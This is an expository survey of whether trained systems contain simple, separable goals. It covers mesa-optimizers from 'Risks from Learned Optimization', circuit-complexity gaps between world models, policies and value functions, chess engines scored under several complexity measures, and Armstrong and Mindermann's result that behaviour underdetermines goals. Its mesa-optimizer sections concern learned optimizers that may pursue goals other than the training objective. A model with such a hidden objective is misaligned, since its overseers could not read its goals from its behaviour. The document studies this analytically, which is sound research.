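*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to trained systems. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans or actions, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The maze agent with the search program is an optimizer, and the one with the table is not. Training is also a search, through possible networks. When it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

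"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a mesa-optimizer is a compressed form of a complex policy, because training has to encode only how to search, not what the search will find. The network also needs less built-in knowledge if it can work out the important features of its surroundings while running. So if training favours short descriptions, and good performance requires a complicated policy, training is more likely to produce a network that searches.

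Their example is a learner that only ever sees one maze. If the maze is long, a list of every turn is longer than a general path-finding program, so a training process that picks the shortest program might produce a system that can solve all mazes. Which is shorter depends on the size of the maze. At two bits a move, a list of turns is shorter than our 7,200-bit program until the path reaches 3,600 moves. No shortest path in a 5-by-5 grid has more than 24 moves, so memorising one takes at most 48 bits, far fewer than the program.

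Variety can favour search as well. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which they count optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the situations, so each one receives

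(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Compared with having no search at all, each situation loses f(x)/N and gains x, so search pays when N is greater than f(x)/x. If a search worth 20 bits costs 10,000 to build, it pays once there are more than 500 kinds of situation, however large P is. The assumption that the situations have nothing in common does much of the work here, because shared structure is exactly what heuristics exploit.

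The argument is strong when the alternative to search is a table of stored actions, but weaker when the alternative is a heuristic. "Go east if you can, otherwise north" is far shorter than a search algorithm, and it is good enough if it suits most of the training mazes. Hubinger and colleagues mention noughts and crosses as a game that simple rules solve perfectly, so training need not produce search. Compression also doesn't require one fixed goal, because a short procedure that picks a goal to suit the surroundings, such as the exit in a maze and the kettle in a kitchen, also avoids storing each plan. The argument matters only if training favours short programs, which Hubinger and colleagues consider unclear for realistic training methods. A later section covers the evidence.

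### Short policies that pursue nothing

If a simple goal keeps a policy's description short, one might use a short description as the test for having a goal. The idea has some appeal because the description of a random table grows with every new situation, while that of an agent that looks for the exit does not. In everyday language, the agent's description is roughly "it is trying to get out."

But a policy that always tries to go north is about the simplest there is. Its program is a single line, much shorter than the search program. An agent with this policy isn't trying to get anywhere. It walks north until it meets a wall and then pushes against it forever.

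We can predict the agent's behavior better from its rule than by assuming that it has the goal of choosing "north" and is bad at pursuing it. An agent with that goal would protect its ability to choose north, for instance by staying out of a cell where its controls jam, but this agent walks straight into such a cell.

One could also restrict the test to goals about the state of the world, not the agent's own choices. This rules out "always go north", but not other examples. Suppose an agent counts the open edges in its maze, divides by four, and goes north, east, south or west according to the remainder. This policy is also short, but it takes the agent to different places in different mazes, and it would not help to treat any outcome in the maze as the agent's goal.

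For any short policy, we can invent a goal of about the same length that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Description length also barely depends on how hard an agent pursues its goal. Perhaps one line of code separates an agent that carries out the best plan it can find from one that picks at random from the best tenth of its plans. The two can still behave very differently, and some proposals for safer agents depend on that difference.

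### Why circuits don't add up

Description lengths add because a program can contain the world model once and call it many times. A circuit has no loops, so every call needs its own gates. A brute-force planner that looks 20 moves ahead, with four possible moves at each step, examines 4²⁰ plans, about 1.1 trillion, and calls the world model 20 times for each. As a circuit, it contains about 22 trillion copies of the world model. A few lines of planning code therefore multiply the gates needed for the world model by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of moves.

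A cleverer planner may avoid this. For the 5-by-5 maze, a circuit can keep one bit per cell, recording whether the exit is within a given number of steps. Extending the range by one step takes an AND and an OR for each of the 80 ways of crossing an edge, so 24 rounds take 3,840 gates. Comparing neighbouring cells and choosing a move takes perhaps 5,000 more. By this rough count, about ten thousand gates replace a table of 55 trillion bits. The circuit is small because a fast planner exists for the maze, and the shortness of the goal "reach the exit" contributes little.

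Hubinger and colleagues argue that penalizing description length during training should favour search, while penalizing running time should favour doing the work in advance and storing the results as heuristics. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative. Testing the conjecture would require a way to tell from a list of gates whether a circuit is searching, and they acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

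### A puzzle with easy moves and a hard value

Zhu and colleagues looked for problems in which the goal and the world are simple, as measured by circuit size, but the solution isn't. Their introductory example is a row of n bits. On each turn, the agent chooses two positions and flips the bits there. It has n turns and earns a reward of 1 on every turn that begins with all the bits at zero.

Computing the goal takes n NOT gates feeding a single AND gate. The world model is almost as simple. A bit changes if exactly one of the two named positions is its own, and a circuit can check this for all the bits at once. For 20 bits, each position number has five binary digits, so recognising a position takes one five-input AND gate. The circuit's depth does not depend on the number of bits, provided that gates may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows only polynomially.

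The optimal value function gives the total reward that the best possible play can earn from each state. Every action changes the number of ones by two or leaves it the same, so an odd number stays odd. With 20 bits and six ones, the agent needs three turns to clear the row. It can then name the same position twice on every remaining turn, which changes nothing, and collect 17. With seven ones, it can never clear the row and earns nothing. The value is therefore positive exactly when the number of ones is even, so adding one OR gate across the output bits of a circuit for the value function gives a circuit for parity.

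The goal and the dynamics both have small circuits of constant depth, but the value function does not, because parity requires exponentially many gates at constant depth.

This gap depends on the limit on depth. If depth can grow with the number of bits, the knockout arrangement from the previous section computes the parity of 20 bits with 76 gates. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) adds that the broader class of problems in Zhu and colleagues' main theorem is easy even for neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Each unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs, so these networks can count easily, which shallow circuits of ANDs and ORs do badly.

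The theorem also concerns the value function, not the policy. In this puzzle the rule "flip the first two remaining ones" is optimal, and a shallow circuit can carry it out. For each pair of positions, a single AND gate checks that both hold ones and that every other position before the second holds a zero. A row of 20 bits needs 190 of these gates, one per pair. If fewer than two ones remain, the agent names the same position twice. An agent can follow this rule without knowing whether the row can be cleared.

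The same is true of the basic version of the broader class. A pointer moves through the bits in a fixed order. At each step, the agent either flips the bit at the pointer or moves the pointer on, and it earns a reward when the bits match a target pattern and the pointer has reached its last position. Computing the value requires counting the bits that are still wrong, but the policy only has to flip the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise move the pointer on.

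Feng and Zhong show a wider gap between how hard it is to act well and how hard it is to predict the outcome. Their agent receives the diagram of a circuit with n gates, whose values all start blank. Each action fills in one gate, and the agent earns a reward once the final gate has the value 1. The best policy is to fill in any blank gate whose inputs are already known, and a small circuit of constant depth can find such a gate. But the value of the starting position, meaning the reward the agent can expect from it, depends on what the whole circuit computes. Finding that value is P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P-complete problems can't be greatly sped up by working on many parts at once.

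Kefan Dong and colleagues found a gap in 2020 by counting straight pieces of a graph instead of gates. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the graph of the next state has only a few straight pieces, but the optimal value function needs exponentially many. This can happen when a simple rule is repeated. For example, suppose each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. The graph of one step has two straight pieces, and the graph of ten steps has 1,024. If the best action now depends on which half of the range the number will be in after ten steps, the policy must switch actions about two thousand times between 0 and 1, which makes it as jagged as the value function. Zhu and colleagues object that Dong's problem is very special and that counting pieces doesn't work for functions in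 general, so they used circuits instead.

Both groups then tested whether such gaps occur in ordinary problems, using robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments and fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the dynamics, the reward and the value function. The value function had by far the largest error in every environment. Feng and Zhong used four environments, networks of several sizes and up to 300,000 data points, and also fitted networks to the policy. The policy's error was always smaller than the value function's but larger than those of the dynamics and reward.

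The experiments are weaker evidence about simulated robots than the theorems are about the cases they cover. Nobody knows a simulated robot's true optimal value function, so both groups fitted a learning algorithm's estimate of it, and some of the error may come from that estimate. The dynamics may look easy to fit because a robot's position changes little from one time step to the next. Feng and Zhong improve on the earlier test by Zhu and colleagues by dividing each error by how much the quantity varies. The earlier test divides by the quantity's average square, which makes anything with a large average look easy to fit.

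### When the best move is hard to find

A small change makes the policy in the parity puzzle hard as well. If the agent can quit on its first turn for half a point, it should quit when the number of ones is odd and play on when it is even, so its first move depends on parity.

Feng and Zhong use this device with a much harder question. Their agent faces a logical formula made of n clauses, each of which is satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "u₁ is true" or "u₄ is false". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for the variables satisfies every clause. On the first turn the agent can give up and take half a point. Otherwise it sets the n variables one after another and earns 1 point if the formula is true and 0 otherwise.

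Constant-depth circuits with polynomially many gates can compute the goal and the dynamics, because it is easy to check a finished assignment and to change one variable. But the optimal first move is to play if the formula has a solution and to give up if it has none. Finding this move is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Feng and Zhong also show that no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many units can compute the optimal policy unless constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve every such problem, which few researchers think they can.

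A brute-force program for this policy is short. It tries all 2ⁿ assignments, about a million for n = 20, and gives up if none works. A widely used conjecture held that every method needs exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every fixed c above zero. The problem remains NP-complete, and the new algorithm may have no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer.

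NP-completeness describes the hardest formulas, which an agent may seldom meet. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even if no efficient method works on every formula, existing solvers and neural networks could do perfectly well on the ones people care about. A trained agent could likewise play Feng and Zhong's game almost perfectly on typical formulas and fail on rare ones.

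Feng and Zhong suggest a possible hierarchy in which the world model is the easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. With few actions, the policy is never much harder to represent than the value function, because anyone who has the optimal value of each action can find the best one by comparing them. But the world model can be harder to represent than the policy. Predicting the weather takes an enormous model, but where it rains every day the best policy is to carry an umbrella.

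### A goal of one bit

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows a more extreme gap. It constructs problems in which the reward is one bit of the state. The dynamics are simple too, since each bit of the next state depends only on the action and a few bits of the current state. Earlier work had shown that it is hard to compute a good policy from the description of such a problem, but left open whether a compact one always exists. A policy could be compact and still hard to find, just as a three-colouring of a map is short to write down but may take a very long time to find. The paper showed that some of these problems have no compact good policy, given an assumption about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

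The construction uses a game between Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, and Arthur, who has little but can toss coins. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Arthur sends random challenges, receives replies, and then accepts or rejects. Complexity theorists had proved around 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind. If the answer is yes, Merlin can always convince Arthur, and if it is no, he almost never can, whatever he does.

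Allender and colleagues put the agent in Merlin's place. The state is the contents of Arthur's memory, and the actions are the bits Merlin sends. The dynamics are random because Arthur tosses coins, but they stay simple because each step of his computation changes a bit of memory based on only a few other bits. The reward is the bit that records whether Arthur has accepted.

Suppose that small circuits could play Merlin with at least a hundredth of the best possible success. We could then combine such a circuit with Arthur's quick calculations, play the game a thousand times, and answer yes if Arthur ever accepts. When the true answer is yes, a perfect Merlin always wins, so the circuit has at least a 1 in 100 chance of winning each game, and the chance that it loses all thousand is at most about 1 in 23,000. When the true answer is no, Arthur is so unlikely to accept in any one game that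 he will almost certainly reject in all thousand. A standard technique removes the remaining randomness, which leaves a small circuit that solves the original problem. The same construction would work for every problem in PSPACE.

P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. If PSPACE does not lie in P/poly, there are infinitely many problem sizes for which no polynomial-size circuit earns even a polynomially small fraction of the best possible reward. Allender and colleagues add that such circuits would do badly from a sizeable share of states. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, they cannot earn even an exponentially small fraction of the best possible reward.

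The assumption that PSPACE is not in P/poly is weaker than the common belief that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits, but it still appears to be unproved in early December 2026. A proof would separate PSPACE from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, because P/poly contains P. The latest major advance does not prove the assumption. Anthropic showed that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Circuits of logic gates may be far more powerful than these, and Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity blog, 24 November 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

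Experts disagree about how long this will last. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might leave the assumption open, because P/poly allows a different circuit for every input length. A proof that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits would settle it, since PSPACE contains NP.

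The additive bound still applies to these problems, and a short program computes the optimal policy. From any state, the program explores every continuation of the game. At the agent's turns it takes the better branch, and at Arthur's coin tosses it averages the two. The program consists of a few dozen lines, the input size, and a copy of Arthur's program, which is the same for every input size. It uses little memory because it stores only the branch it is exploring. But a game with 100 turns and coin tosses in total has 2¹⁰⁰ possible endings, and at a billion endings a second the program would need about 40 trillion years to choose one move.

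This policy has low complexity under K. It is also low under Kt, which adds only the logarithm of the running time. If the state has 500 bits, printing the whole policy takes something like 2⁶⁰⁰ steps, which adds about 600 bits. If the assumption holds, the policy is enormously complex under KT and circuit size.

A real network can perform only a limited number of operations before it acts, so on large problems of this kind it can't implement the optimal policy for the one-bit goal. It could instead contain the goal and a planner that stops early. Its behaviour would then fit the goal where a little planning is enough and depart from it elsewhere. Someone who saw only the behaviour might mistake the departures for evidence of a different goal.

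## What does playing chess to win cost under each measure?

Chess programs all work within a limit of this kind, but in very different ways. Some search through future moves using only four kilobytes of code. Others choose a move by running the position through a neural network with hundreds of millions of weights. When few pieces remain, a program can also look up the result of perfect play in tables of many terabytes. All of these methods serve the goal of winning, but which is simplest depends on the measure.

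### Three ways to play

Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* describes a contest at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) for engines of at most 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits. Such an engine uses minimax to look several moves ahead and scores the positions where the search stops with a short formula that mostly counts pieces.

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player 200 points ahead should score about 76 per cent. Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* rates Ice4, the winner of the fourth contest, at 3,041. In May 2025, Chessdom (2025) put 4k engines above 3,100, shortly after Stockfish, the strongest engine, had passed 3,700. A separate *CEGT* list by Schüle (2024) rates Ice4 at 2,913 and Stockfish at 3,622, a gap at which Ice4 should score less than 2 per cent against Stockfish.

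These engines compute a great deal for their size. CCRL (2025), a volunteer rating group, scales its time limits to an Intel i7-4770K processor, and one of its lists allows 40 moves in 15 minutes. That is an average of 22.5 seconds a move, or about 79 billion clock cycles at 3.5 billion a second.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did most of the computing in advance. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. These 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does no explicit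 search, though a later section discusses whether chess networks look ahead internally. The network isn't a stored table of positions, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

At 32 bits per weight, the network takes 8.6 billion bits. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chessformer* that it performs 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, assuming 20 legal moves. Their own network, Leela-CF, is stronger and has 191 million weights, or 6.1 billion bits. It can choose a move in a single pass, which takes 7.6 billion operations, or by comparing the positions after each legal move, which takes 152 billion.

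Endgame tables store the results of perfect play. The seven-piece tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes and took five months to build, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. That is 147 trillion bits, or about a third of a bit per position, because the format compresses well. Choosing a move takes a few dozen lookups, perhaps 100,000 steps. The tables never turn a won position into a draw, but they have no rating because they can't play the opening. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, going from six pieces to seven makes the tables about 115 times as large, from 149 gibibytes to 16.7 tebibytes. Lichess now has partial eight-piece tables, which cover about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

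### Ratings on different scales

Elo ratings only have meaning relative to a pool of opponents, since adding the same number to every rating in a pool changes no prediction. It would therefore be wrong to subtract the network's rating from Ice4's. Ruoss and colleagues' network earned 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess but 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest the ratings differ because people resign lost positions that the network might fail to win, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

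Ruoss and colleagues call a rating of 2,895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They object that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that none of these networks has a record at slow time limits, which would be needed to settle a claim of grandmaster level.

Even Stockfish's rating varies between lists, partly because the lists test different versions. Schüle's list has it at 3,622 and Chessdom has it above 3,700. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a CCRL rating of 3,652 for April 2026. In Ruoss and colleagues' own tournament, which included no 4,096-byte engine, Stockfish had only 50 milliseconds for each legal move and its rating was 2,711. Ice4 is probably stronger than the network at slow time limits, but the size of the gap can't be worked out from these ratings.

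### Scoring the programs

The following table scores each program as it stands. Both Kt and KT use the running time for one move here, although Kt normally counts the time to print the whole policy. Printing moves for 10⁴⁵ positions would add only about 150 bits to Kt. The step counts mix clock cycles with arithmetic operations, so small differences between them mean little.

| | 4,096-byte engine | Network of Ruoss and colleagues | Leela-CF, single pass | Seven-piece tables |
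|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 32,768 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 6.1 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Steps per move | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 7.6 × 10⁹ | about 10⁵ |
| Kt | 32,768 + 37 | 8.6 × 10⁹ + 39 | 6.1 × 10⁹ + 33 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ + 17 |
| KT | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gates, roughly | 8 × 10¹⁴ or more | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹³ |

By length, the small engine is simplest, the networks come next, and the tables are by far the most complex. Kt gives the same order because the logarithm of the running time never adds more than 39 bits.

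Under KT, Leela-CF becomes simpler than the small engine. The two would tie if each step added about a twelfth of a bit to the score. With a time limit of one second a move, the small engine would score 3.5 billion and be the simplest again, though it would play worse. The tables remain last, and would beat the small engine only if each step added about 1,900 bits or more.

Ranking by circuit size nearly reverses the order. At roughly a thousand gates per arithmetic operation, Ruoss and colleagues' network needs 4 × 10¹⁴ gates and Leela-CF needs 8 × 10¹². The tables need fewer gates than they have bits. Numbering their positions takes 49 bits, so by Lupanov's result about 2⁴⁹/49, or 11 trillion, gates are enough for each bit of output. Eight output bits are enough to name a move, since no chess position has more than 218 legal moves.

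The small engine's circuit needs a separate layer of gates for each of the 79 billion clock cycles. If a simple processor takes 10,000 gates, the circuit has about 8 × 10¹⁴ gates before counting memory. If every layer also copies 64 megabytes of working memory, the total rises to about 4 × 10¹⁹. We know how to build circuits of these sizes, but much smaller ones may exist. The estimates are too rough to rank the tables against Ruoss and colleagues' network, but the hundredfold gap between Leela-CF and the small engine is harder to attribute to estimation error.

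The engine also depends on things that its 4,096 bytes don't include. The smallest version of *4ku*, by kz04px, is compressed source code that the user's computer compiles at every launch, so its length leaves out the compiler. If the compiler takes 30 megabytes, including it adds 240 million bits, more than 7,000 times the length of the engine. *4k.c*, by Masaitis, is a finished executable that needs neither a compiler nor the standard C library, though it still needs a particular type of processor. Even with the compiler included, the engine is far shorter than either network.

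### Equal strength at different costs

Ice4 and the networks have no common rating scale, but AlphaZero and Leela-CF can be compared more directly. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network to guide a tree search. With 400 search steps a move, its rating was 2,470 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Monroe and colleagues anchored their ratings to the same network, and Leela-CF's rating was 2,466 when it compared the positions after each legal move.

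AlphaZero has 27.6 million weights, or about 0.9 billion bits. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) puts one run of AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations, so 400 runs take about 708 billion. Leela-CF has seven times as many weights but performs less than a quarter of the operations. AlphaZero is simpler by length and by Kt, but Leela-CF is simpler by KT, at about 158 billion against AlphaZero's 709 billion. The two programs have the same goal and almost the same strength, so knowing the goal and the strength isn't enough to work out which program is simpler under a given measure.

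### Scoring the policies instead

These scores belong to particular programs. The policies' own scores can be far lower.

A short program can generate the tables by listing every position with up to seven pieces, marking the checkmates, and working backwards to find which positions lead to them. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits. Five months on one 3.5-gigahertz processor is 4.5 × 10¹⁶ cycles, which adds 56 bits to Kt. If the real build used a thousand such processors, that would add only about ten more bits. So the policy in the tables has a Kt of roughly 80,000, although the tables take 147 trillion bits to store. KT is still lower for the stored tables, because rebuilding them for every move would give a value at least 300 times as high.

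Networks that learn from self-play also have a short description. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.32 million weights from a random start, using no human games, in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The weights take 202 million bits. If the training code takes a megabyte and the run is exactly repeatable, the policy's description length is at most about 8 million bits plus the length of the random seed. The description of Ruoss and colleagues' network is harder to shorten this way because its training data include ten million human games. At 80 half-moves a game and four bits a half-move, the games alone take 3.2 billion bits.

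### How much search can training replace?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then tested some of them on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about 15 times less search with no loss of strength, down to a single node.

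For a fixed strength, the required search is therefore proportional to the training computation raised to the power −1.18. Suppose a network has used 10¹⁵ operations in training and needs 512 nodes a move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed Jones's data, gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per node for one of the networks. Training for another 9 × 10¹⁵ operations reduces the search to about 34 nodes, which saves nearly 2 billion operations a move. After about 4.6 million moves, the operations saved equal those added in training.

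Jones had expected that gaining strength through training would take much more compute than gaining it through search. Search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may come up.

The exchange rate compares two amounts of computation, not computation with program length. A network can train for ten times as long without gaining any weights, and KT doesn't include the extra training. If we instead describe the policy by the program that trains it, a tenfold increase in training adds about 3.3 bits to Kt.

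*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates Jones's result but doesn't remeasure the exchange rate, and no direct replication seems to have appeared. The rate probably depends on the game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew much more slowly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex.

Braun's results show how much strength search adds in chess. With the same weights, a network rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Nearly 1,600 points therefore came from running time. After the first 100 searches, each tenfold increase added fewer points than the last: 469, 189 and 137. In Hex, ten times the training added about 500 points where strength was rising steadily, so Jones's exchange rate between training and search implies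 about 425 points for ten times the search. In chess, only the increase from 100 to 1,000 searches added about that much. Braun did not measure how much extra training would replace the later, less productive searches.

### Changing the goal to losing

Now suppose the goal is to lose as fast as possible against an opponent who still plays to win. The following account of what would have to change in each system comes from reasoning about how the systems work, not from experiments.

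In the small engine, a programmer can find and edit the score for checkmate. Reversing its sign takes very little code, but the usual search treats whatever is good for one player as bad for the other, so the engine would choose moves as if its opponent were trying to avoid giving checkmate. To model an opponent who still tries to win, the programmer would have to score positions separately for each player and change the shortcuts that skip unpromising branches.

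The formula for judging positions must also change. Reversing it makes the engine give away pieces, which isn't always the fastest way to lose. From the starting position, White can be checkmated on Black's second move without losing a piece. The programmer would have to replace piece counts with something like the exposure of the engine's own king. The move generator and most of the search can stay, and even a complete rewrite involves at most 32,768 bits.

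Ruoss and colleagues' program looks even easier to redirect. It already predicts the chance of winning after each move, so one edit makes it choose the lowest prediction instead of the highest. The edited program would probably lose many games, but not as fast as possible. The training data give every forced checkmate a win percentage of 100, whether it takes one move or ten, so the network has little basis for telling a quick win from a slow one. In ordinary play, one of Ruoss and colleagues' networks passed up a checkmate in three moves and started on one that took five. In other games their programs switched between winning plans without finishing. A program that chose the lowest prediction would likely switch between ways of losing too. Its predictions would also be wrong for the new goal, because Stockfish's original estimates assume that both players will keep trying to win.

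Such an edit would not make Leela-CF in single-pass mode lose quickly. The network gives each move a probability of being the one a strong search would choose. Dozens of bad moves have probabilities near zero, and training did little to rank them from bad to worst, so choosing the least likely move would produce an odd selection of poor moves. Losing quickly would require retraining, though not necessarily from scratch. Miłosz and colleagues changed the play of a released Chessformer network in about two thousand training steps. They also found that a version trained further on puzzles alone solved more puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points, so training for a new objective can damage abilities that the old one required.

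A network combined with search lies somewhere between these cases. Braun's program repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.5 · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's estimated value, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move. Reversing the sign of Q changes what the search looks for, but P still favours moves that win. An unvisited blunder with a P of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.15 after 100 visits to the position and 4.7 after 100,000. Since Q only ranges from −1 to 1, a long search is certain to try the blunder, while a short one may never do so. The more the program relies on search, the less its old habits matter. The estimates behind Q would still assume that both sides play to win, though the search finds actual checkmates from the rules.

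The endgame tables can also provide a crude policy for losing. The program looks up each legal move and picks one that leaves the opponent with a won position. When no such move exists, the tables don't show which move leads towards a loss. They also don't show the fastest loss, because they record the distance to the next capture or pawn move, not to checkmate. Tables of distances to checkmate exist, but for seven pieces they are about eight times the size, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Even those assume that the losing side resists for as long as possible. In one position on Lichess, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture, while a player trying to lose might give up the piece almost at once. Correct tables for the new goal could differ in any of the 424 trillion positions. The program that builds them would need only a new rule for the side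 trying to lose, but it would then have to run another long computation.

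## Can behaviour show which part of a policy is the goal?

The small chess engine's code keeps the goal separate from the search, so a programmer can redirect the engine by editing its score for checkmate. No one designed this separation into people or most trained networks. Before we can call such a system's goal simple, we need a decomposition, which is a way of splitting its policy into a planner and a goal that together reproduce it. The same policy may have a one-line goal under one decomposition and an enormous goal under another.

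In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether behaviour determines the right decomposition. They were thinking of people, who make systematic mistakes, so they couldn't use the usual assumption that a person's behaviour is the best way to get what that person wants. In their set-up, a planner p is any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π for every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

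### A shopper and some chocolate

A shopper might make two yes-or-no decisions about chocolate, saying no while writing a list at home and yes at the till, where the chocolate is on display. The two decisions alternate whatever the shopper chooses, so the best plan for any reward function is to take the action with the higher reward each time.

This shopper's behaviour fits two different explanations. Most people would say that the shopper wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation, but someone who loves chocolate and is bad at writing lists would behave the same way.

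Suppose a reward function gives each of the four combinations of state and action a reward of −1, 0 or 1. There are then 3⁴ = 81 reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the shopper's policy. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because for any policy π, some planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

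An assistant that takes over the shopping without knowing the shopper's goal can serve it badly. If the assistant always says no, but the true reward function gives 1 for yes and −1 for no, each decision loses the shopper 2 points. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1 point, and no other method does better. In general, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest loss possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann later applied it to goals inferred from behaviour.

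### Short explanations that nobody would choose

A preference for simple explanations usually overcomes results like this, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for short descriptions does not rule out three pairs that they call degenerate. The table lists these three, the ordinary explanation of the shopper, and that explanation with both parts negated. All five produce the same behaviour. The last column shows what would happen if a perfect planner, which always takes the better-rewarded action, replaced the planner in each pair.

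| Pair | Reward function | Planner | With a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 for no and −1 for yes, in both places | Takes the better action at home and the worse one at the till | No at home, no at the till |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the shopper's policy | Anything is equally good |
| Greedy | 1 for doing what the shopper does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the higher reward | No at home, yes at the till |
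| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing what the shopper does, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lower reward | Yes at home, no at the till |
| Health, negated | 1 for yes and −1 for no, in both places | Takes the worse action at home and the better one at the till | Yes at home, yes at the till |

To see why the degenerate pairs are short, start with any compatible pair and run its planner on its reward function. The result is a program for π. A line or two turns this program into the indifferent pair: a planner that returns π regardless, and a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, we need a reward function that runs π and checks whether the action matches, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Two minus signs then give the anti-greedy pair. If these additions never take more than c bits, then

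K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R). This includes the shortest one, so each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. At 240 bits a line, four lines of additions would make c equal to 960.

The negated pair (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R) because −p is defined as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Negating both parts takes a few bits, and doing it twice restores the original, so neither version can be more than a few bits longer than the other. Engineers routinely use this freedom when they write an objective as a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise.

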